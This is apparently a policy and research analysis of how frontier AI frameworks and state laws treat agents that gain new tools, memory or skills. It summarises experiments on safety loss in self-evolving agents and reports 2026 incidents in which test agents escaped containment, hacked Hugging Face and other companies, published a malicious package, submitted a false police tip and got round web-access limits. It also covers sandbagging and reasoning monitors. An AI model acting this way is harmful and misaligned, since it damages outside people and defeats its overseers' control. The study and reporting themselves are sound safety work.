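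| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers whom the framework does not name |

OpenAI's rule comes closest to covering tools. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in deployment conditions means the model's Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and adding "significant new features". A fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly.

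The rule mentions both the Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report, which explains why that is safe enough. This matters because a new tool can make the Safeguards Report out of date even if the model is no more capable. One argument that OpenAI accepts in a Safeguards Report is that a model cannot cause the harm because its permissions are restricted and it lacks the necessary output channels. If OpenAI had relied on an agent's inability to send messages, for example, adding an email tool would invalidate that argument, while the Capabilities Report might still be accurate.

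Google uses the AI Act's phrase "substantial modification" but gives it a narrower meaning. A later version of a model needs a full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google normally checks for such changes after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Connecting a tool involves no training, so it would not normally prompt this check. Yet Google predicts in the same document that any acceleration of AI research will come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone". Google also monitors its models after release, which might reveal problems the check missed.

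Anthropic relies mostly on scheduled reviews. Each of its Risk Reports covers every publicly deployed model, so Anthropic reviews an old model with new tools within six months, even if nobody thought the tools important. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

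One of Anthropic's danger thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some ability to act autonomously and deceptively. A model could therefore cross this threshold because its users gave it wider permissions. Anthropic also promises to keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy departures. If a report relied on restricted permissions, loosening them would be such a departure.

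More frequent assessments are not always better. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its model assessments from three months to six. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished its latest round three days late because staff wanted more time to get the best performance out of the model. It concluded that the three-month interval led to rushed tests.

### How OpenAI restates the EU duties

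In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The framework gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

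The EU Code's list of examples includes additional tools, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI also says it will skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code allows this only if the model's tendencies and affordances are unchanged too, and affordances include its tools. OpenAI's wording could therefore let it skip the update for a model that had gained a payment service but scored the same in tests, while a literal reading of the Code would not. OpenAI might still notice the change through the lighter tests it occasionally runs, for instance when it suspects that a model's risk profile has materially changed, but it does not commit to running them.

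### Who can overrule the company

People inside each company make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information. The Trust can also ask for an outside review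 at other times.

Google's framework has a single paragraph on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but not who carries them out. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgment. This criticism is fair for tools in particular, because an employee who thinks a connector needs a new assessment before launch has to know whom to tell.

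### Testing with strong tools as a safety margin

The companies try to allow for later tools in a model's first assessment, which is a good reason not to assess it again whenever it gains one. In capability elicitation, evaluators try to draw out the most that a model can do by giving it tools, a good harness, plenty of computing time and well-designed instructions. OpenAI also tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. Google tries to test with the kinds of harnesses and other additions that people are likely to build around the model.

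The harness can make a large difference. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a certain type of server in 5% of attempts. If a harness lets it try 20 times and can recognise a success, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

An evaluator who allows one attempt would report a 5% success rate. If a customer later adds a simple program that repeats attempts, the same model would succeed 64% of the time without any retraining. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, including "best-of-N" (generating several answers and keeping the best). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

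The argument for elicitation can be put more exactly with the notation from the first section, where M is the model and T its set of tools. Let D(M, T) be the greatest danger that M poses with T, and let T* be the strong set of tools used in the tests. If every tool in T also belongs to T*, and adding tools never makes a model less dangerous, then:

D(M, T) ≤ D(M, T*)

If the model stays below a danger threshold with all the tools in T*, it should also stay below it with only some of them. An evaluator who has tested a model with a browser, a code workspace and email does not need to test it again when a customer connects only email.

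A company can include tools in the threshold itself. OpenAI classes a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, a "tool-augmented" version can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". Because the classification already assumes good tools, OpenAI need not revise it when a customer connects a vulnerability scanner.

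OpenAI made both of those judgments before releasing Astra. It is hard to find a public example of a company revising its judgment of a model because the model gained a tool after release. This may be because elicitation works well, or because companies seldom look for such cases.

### Where the margin runs out

The inequality holds only for tools like those in T*, and developers keep inventing better ones. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but sets no deadline. A test result can thus become outdated even if the company does not change the model or its own products.

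The tests also have to reveal the model's full abilities. Some models may deliberately perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds a model able and inclined to do this, it plans to use an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities, but both responses depend on detecting the sandbagging first.

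Combinations of tools are also hard to test. Giving a model ten tools at once does not test every way of using them together, because the model may need only two of them for its tasks. For example, if evaluators asked it to break into a test server and it used only the code workspace, they would learn little about whether it could use a calendar and an email account to impersonate a manager.

Private data and real accounts are even harder to reproduce. The first section's definition of an agent also included its environment, E, and its authority, P. An evaluator can create a fake company with invented emails, but a real mailbox may contain a forgotten password, and a message from a real colleague's account will persuade people who would ignore a stranger. Testing the model with a fake mailbox measures its skill at using email, but not what it could do with access to a particular real mailbox.

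Elicitation should therefore work best for harms that depend mostly on a model's knowledge and skill. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for instance, examine whether a model can give useful technical advice and work with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Connecting the model to an employer's calendar will not add to its knowledge of biology. Elicitation gives much less assurance about fraud, leaks or deleted files, which depend heavily on what the agent can access.

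Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cybersecurity and manipulation. If companies published a full list of the tools, permissions and accounts in each test, deployers could check whether their own agents had any that the evaluators had not tried.

### California's test for a modified model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Connecting a tool adds nothing to the total, as under the EU's compute test.

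A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI says these risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

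SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore largely writes the test it must follow. This lets the people who know the model best adapt the test as models change, but two companies could treat the same new tool differently and both comply with the law.

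OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but the document has no separate test for substantial modification. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects a material change in a model's risk profile. A powerful new tool could meet the second condition, but OpenAI would still not be committed to running the tests. Google's two-part test is more definite, and under it a new tool is unlikely to count as a substantial modification unless the model itself has also changed. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

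California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. This duty applies whether or not anyone has modified the model. If an agent used a new tool to carry out a deadly cyberattack, its developer might have to report the attack even though it never had to report the tool.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act appears to use the same trigger, a new or substantially modified model. If so, a developer will probably choose one definition of substantial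 modification for both states.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could make vague frameworks harder to defend. An auditor might ask which tools a company launched during the year and why it decided that none of them called for a new assessment, and a company that had never written down its reasons would struggle to answer.

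### The office assistant under the frameworks and state laws

None of the four changes to the office assistant would make the employer or the software company responsible for a modified frontier model. All three laws are aimed at companies that develop such models, and the software company has only built on one, while the employer has only used it. The model's developer would not have to publish a new report either, since each change affects a single customer and leaves the model unchanged.

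The company frameworks lead to the same result, because they address harms very different from unfair treatment of job applicants after change 1. Anthropic's threshold for access to sensitive assets does not cover the applicant database either, because the threshold concerns sabotage that could make a global catastrophe more likely.

The free software package in change 2 could matter if thousands of other agents also installed it and became much better at repeating and checking their own work. The model's developer would then have learned that its tests used a weaker harness than its customers now have. If that developer were OpenAI, its promise to watch for better elicitation techniques would give it a reason to repeat the tests, even though it had neither changed the model nor launched a feature.

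The companies differ more clearly over the wider version of change 3, in which the developer lets every customer's agents open accounts and spend up to €200. OpenAI would probably have to treat this as a significant new feature and, before launch, check whether its reports still applied. Google's test would not clearly require a new assessment, because the feature does not create a new version of the model. Anthropic would cover the model in its next Risk Report, which could come up to six months after the launch.

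In change 4, the storage supplier adds the delete function, so the model's developer might have no record of a launch to review, even if it offered the connector to all its customers. OpenAI's rule could still apply because the model's deployment conditions would have changed, but someone at OpenAI would first have to notice the new function and consider it significant.

Under SB 53, the developer could remove much of the doubt about such cases in its own framework. It could state, for example, that a model counts as substantially modified when all customers' agents gain the power to spend money, open accounts or delete files. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report before or when it launched the €200 feature, even though the model's training had not changed.

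## Experiments with agents that write, install or remember

Company frameworks and state laws focus mostly on changes in the model. But an agent can also change by saving material as it works, such as reusable scripts, procedures for recurring jobs, or notes on earlier tasks. Researchers have measured how such additions affect agents' abilities and safety while the model's weights stay fixed.

Agents that build their own tools date from at least 2023. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) lists several early examples. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, built a library of small, reusable programs. CREATOR separated making a tool from using it, and in *LLMs as Tool Makers*, agents built tools for other agents to call. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes this as a shift from tool users to tool makers, but warns that a new tool is often "a brittle script,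 not a reliable function".

### How much self-made tools help

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that writes tools while it fixes software. It starts with only a command line, and after each step the harness prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. They compared it with an agent that had the same model and command line but no such prompts. On 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% without new tools and 75.4% with them, a gain of 24 problems. Three other models gained just over three percentage points each. On a random subset of 50 problems, Claude's score rose from 62% to 76%, but that difference is only seven problems.

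Most of these tools made existing abilities easier to use. One searched code while skipping irrelevant folders and showed only the first 20 matches, which a skilled programmer could do with a long command. Others were more specialised, such as a reader for a file format used in library catalogues. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), on agents that repair security flaws, also concludes that self-made tools mainly save effort. Stored experience did more to raise the best performance the agents could reach.

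Tool-making can also make an agent perform worse. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, solved 44% of the 50 problems without tool creation and 14% with it, because it often got stuck in a loop. Testing with strong tools therefore gives developers less of a safety margin than they hope for, because a harness that confuses a model could lead them to underestimate what it can do with simpler tools.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found no clear gain from having an agent write its own tools. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 sessions of 11 related tasks, in which a tool written for one task could help with later ones. Without new tools, the agent completed 33.7% of the tasks that the researchers could check automatically. With three methods of writing tools, it completed 35.8%, 29.2% and 28.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than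 about eight percentage points.

They then tested the tools themselves on inputs the agent had not seen. Of 222 tools, 215 passed none of the tests for the job they were written to do, while hand-written programs for the same jobs passed them all. The faulty tools ran without error messages and returned wrong answers. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that even leading models struggle to build a precise, working tool in one attempt.

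The difference from Live-SWE-agent may be due partly to the models and partly to how long the tools last. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools within a single problem, where it can notice and correct a fault. A faulty tool that an agent keeps for later tasks can go on producing errors. If the office assistant saved a faulty script for converting dates, it might schedule interviews on the wrong day for months.

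### What accumulated memory does to safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the study that drew attention to the safety problem. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without its notes. Without them, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

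That result comes from one model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that gathered experience only from harmless tasks. Afterwards, every model carried out harmful requests more often, both on websites and in a simulated household.

A longer prompt can itself affect a model, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control on five of the models. They removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful web requests that each agent carried out:

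| Model | Before gaining experience | With stored experience | With a longer prompt but no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the memory caused most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues explain that the stored experience describes how to finish tasks and contains no examples of stopping, so an agent that has just read three accounts of completed tasks is more likely to complete the next one.

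They also examined individual cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 5% of GPT-4o's cases on websites and 39% of Claude's in the household, the memory had only helped the agent format its commands correctly. Those agents had been harmless only because they were failing at the task, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in ability.

Agents can give unsafe advice without misleading memories, but such memories can make it more common. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed correct and misleading entries in agents' memories and gave the agents three rounds of related tasks. Memory made a large difference in 108 cases where users asked for advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27% of these cases without memory and 67% with it.

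In 83 cases where agents carried out work with tools, memory had little effect on safety. Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78% of first-round cases without memory and 77% with it, and in 89% of third-round cases either way. The rate rose even without memory, probably because the later tasks were harder to do safely rather than because memory gradually corrupted the agent.

### Tools and skills that agents write or import

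Shao and colleagues tested tools that agents write for themselves, using 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent might write a tool, such as one that unpacks compressed files. In the second, it faced a similar job with a hidden danger, such as a compressed file designed to overwrite part of the operating system. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks: in 34.5% of the second tasks the tool was insecure, and in 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

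Shao and colleagues did not report how often the same agents would have made the same mistakes if they had written fresh code each time. The experiment therefore shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but not that saving tools made the agents less safe.

The test of imported tools is closer to change 2, in which the office assistant installs a package. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often refused 27 samples (7.3%), while GPT-4o refused one.

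Besides programs, agents can save skills, which are usually written procedures for a kind of task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) erased everything between tasks except the agent's skills, so any lasting change had to come from them. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak.

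Mao and colleagues ran 525 tasks on each of 21 combinations of an agent program and a method for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests. On average, agents caused harm in 13.1% of the tasks in that session. When the researchers replaced the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

The two experiments measured different things, which explains why this result seems to conflict with the finding that harmless experience reduces safety. Zhao and colleagues gave agents harmful requests at the end, while Mao and colleagues gave them harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that ordinary experience makes an agent more willing to obey a harmful request, but less often leads it to do harm when nobody has asked for any.

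In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) did find such harm after ordinary work, in a setting much like the office assistant's. They gave a personal assistant 89 files of invented emails, appointments, health records and finances. During a series of everyday tasks, it could revise either its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. They then stopped the revisions and compared it with an assistant that had never changed. The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, against 35.7% for the unchanged ones, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged ones failed none.

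The zero is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant passed and the changed one failed. Across all 3,435 tests tried during the search, the changed assistants failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). Even this gap may overstate the difference, since the search kept rewriting tasks to bring out failures in the changed assistant. The results are good evidence that such failures exist, but not of how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

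Tools and skills were the riskiest of the three kinds of change, leading to failures in 134 of 240 tests, compared with 93 for standing instructions and 89 for memory. In one case, the assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only when told to, although hiding them should have been the default. A mistake like this recurs whenever the agent runs the tool, even if the agent's reasoning at that moment looks sensible.

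The categories overlap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the contents of a memory can later become a rule in a workflow or an input to a tool. For example, if an assistant saves a note that "Priya always gets the salary file" and later acts on it, that memory works like a permission.

### When safety held or recovered

Agents that rewrite their own instructions can become more resistant to attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents. Agents could rewrite a file of their own standing instructions after reading posts. The researchers gave four models the file that one model had rewritten, then attacked them with web pages containing hidden commands. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against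 Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%.

The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 attacks, so for two of the models the improvement was a single attack. The forum was also unusual because 38% of its most popular posts discussed safety or attacks. Still, the result fits the prompt-length experiment, since in both cases what the agent had read mattered more than the fact that it had changed.

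Simple instructions can partly reverse the damage. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Telling agents to check a project's safety before turning it into a tool worked better, raising one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%. But an attacker needs only one malicious project to be accepted, and that model still failed to refuse nearly a third of them.

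Stronger remedies often make the agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to an agent's memory, which largely stopped the rise in harmful actions, but the agent then refused harmless requests too. Mao and colleagues built a filter that checks each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In tests on OpenClaw, the filter cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A less strict version left harm at 5.3% and completion at 52.0%, which seems a much better trade-off.

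When Xie and colleagues let agents correct their own memories, Gemini's rate of unsafe advice in the first round fell from 67% to 19%, below its 27% rate with no memory. The agents could also search the web in these cases, which may explain why they did better than without memory.

Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from memory or standing instructions, but only 55% of those from tools and skills, where the fault may never appear in the reasoning. An employer that lets its assistant write tools would need to test the tools as well as monitor the assistant's reasoning.

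### Measuring drift over long runs

The best-known attempt to measure gradual change is the Agent Stability Index. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures in four groups: how consistent the agent's answers are (C), how it uses tools (T), how well several agents coordinate (I), and whether its behaviour stays within its usual bounds (B). Each group score is the average of three measures and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the agent's first 20 interactions. The index is a weighted sum:

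ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

Rath counts an agent as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. He reports that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as much human help.

These figures come entirely from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows using assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models, and the simulation's settings determined which answers were correct. Confusingly, the paper's list of limitations describes the data as coming "from enterprise applications in financial services". The figures show what would happen if agents drifted as the simulation assumes, and are not evidence that deployed agents drift this way.

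The index also has design problems. The rate of human intervention is one of its twelve measures, so it is unsurprising that systems with low scores needed more intervention. The weights also mean that a change in tool use can never set off the alarm by itself. If an assistant switches to completely different tools and everything else stays the same, T falls from 1 to 0 and the index falls to exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold.

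Experiments with real models give better evidence, though they cover shorter periods. Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps as the agents gained experience. Harmful actions rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

Change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its behaviour was stable until around round 60, when it began to act unsafely much more often. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is one run with ten test questions, so little can be concluded from the timing, but a single rewarded mistake is a plausible cause. Such a sudden change also fits badly with the term "drift", which Nannini and colleagues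 use in their legal analysis.

### How closely the experiments resemble products

The experiments with skills used the most realistic software. Mao and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, which many programmers use, but ran all the agents on a single Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, instead of the models Anthropic and OpenAI supply with them. Half of the tasks from which the agents learned were malicious, a proportion few employers face, although the researchers found three malicious tasks were enough to cause most of the damage.

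Many of the other results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o. Newer models may be more careful, but in the study by Das and colleagues, the changed assistants using the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 30% of the safety tests, compared with 61% for Kimi K2.5. In most of the studies, other AI models judged whether an action was unsafe, which can introduce errors.

Real deployments also have protections that the experiments left out. An employer can stop an assistant from installing software, require approval for each email, or delete its memory every night. But real users reward shortcuts. Xie and colleagues simulated users who praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, and found that unsafe behaviour increased from round to round.

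For the office assistant, the evidence is most relevant to change 2. An assistant allowed to install any package would probably accept a malicious one unless its instructions or its harness made it check. The personal-assistant experiment also applies to change 1 because it shows how rules learned in one setting can expose private records in another. None of these studies measured what happens when an agent opens an account for itself (change 3) or when a supplier expands a remote tool (change 4).

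### What a test at release would have predicted

A test without memory would have badly underestimated the coding agent's risk. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests without memory, but carried out a fifth of them after three rounds of ordinary programming. Such a test also would not have shown which ways of saving skills were dangerous. In Mao and colleagues' study, agents caused almost no harm without saved skills, but with them the rate of harm ranged from zero to 30.7%, depending on the combination of agent and method.

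A release test would have been more useful for choosing between models. In the five-model comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest before and after gaining experience, and Qwen3-8B was the least safe both times. The test would have ranked the models correctly but understated how often they carried out harmful web requests by 5 to 16 percentage points.

Developers could correct much of this before release by letting an agent work through a few hundred ordinary tasks, keeping whatever it has saved, and then repeating the safety tests. They could also plant malicious packages among those it is likely to install. These tests would not reproduce a particular employer's files or users. The length of the trial would also matter, since the customer-service agent would have passed at round 50, shortly before it learned that refunds earn good ratings.

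## The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their intended access

Developers test agents before release so that dangerous behaviour appears where it can do no harm. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic also found that agents had submitted forms and got around access limits on public websites during tasks unrelated to hacking.

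### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident happened during tests of hacking skill, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes one intended exception, which let the agents install certain software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted.

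The agents reached the internet anyway and began to exchange messages and divide up work. In July, they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly around that time.

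OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and a day later OpenAI connected them to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public.

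OpenAI then quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

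### Anthropic's and Google's hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and Anthropic stated in its instructions that the agent had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the companies had left access open without either of them knowing.

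In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 opened an email account and an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package there. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In a third case, an internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

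Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the first day of the review. In August, it found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth case and the results of the wider search in September.

Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Google said the model had used login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

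The UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave agents internet access in its tests, but they were not supposed to use it against anyone outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the agent registered accounts with outside internet services in one of them. The institute published its findings on Mythos 5 on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

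### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The agent submitted a tip through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They complained about the delay, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

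The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude ran commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access in all its internal tests.

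Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents. That seems fair, although in Philadelphia it was the police site's spam filter that kept the tip from detectives.

A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed the problem in Philadelphia, because the agent was meant to use live websites and a tool that can fill in one form can usually fill in others. Somebody would have had to specify which forms the agent could submit and enforce that limit outside the model.

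### How long the companies took to notice

The companies' reports and the police statement give these dates:

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the company found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Anthropic: first three hacking cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic: fourth hacking case | January | August | By 9 September |
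| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |

Anthropic began notifying the victims within three days of identifying the first three hacking cases. Most of the delay came before it identified them, because nobody was reading the records. The victims were not a reliable source of warnings either. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

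Better monitoring could shorten these delays. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well on a different one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

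### A wrong description of the agent's access

A hacking test in a sealed environment looks low-risk because nothing inside it is real. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ran these tests without many of their products' safeguards, which would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The companies had misdescribed the agent's environment (E in the first section's notation), so they misjudged the risk of the whole agent.

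OpenAI's mistaken belief that the environment was sealed also made the agents more dangerous, because it led the company to run them in a much less protective harness than ChatGPT's. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its standing instructions.

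Anthropic's description was wrong from the start, and checking every connection before the tests could have revealed this. OpenAI had tested its environment beforehand, but its description became wrong while the agents were running. Another check beforehand might have found nothing, so OpenAI needed to observe what the agents were reaching as they ran. The same is true of change 4 to the office assistant, where a connector becomes able to delete files while the employer's records still describe it as read-only.

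An accurate description would not have been enough to prevent harm. The UK institute knew that its agents had internet access, and some still went beyond the exercise. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed its own incidents on the faulty set-up, since the agents had reason to think that everything they found was simulated. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence had little effect, and the agent stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the model had reasoned selectively in favour of continuing and had been reckless.

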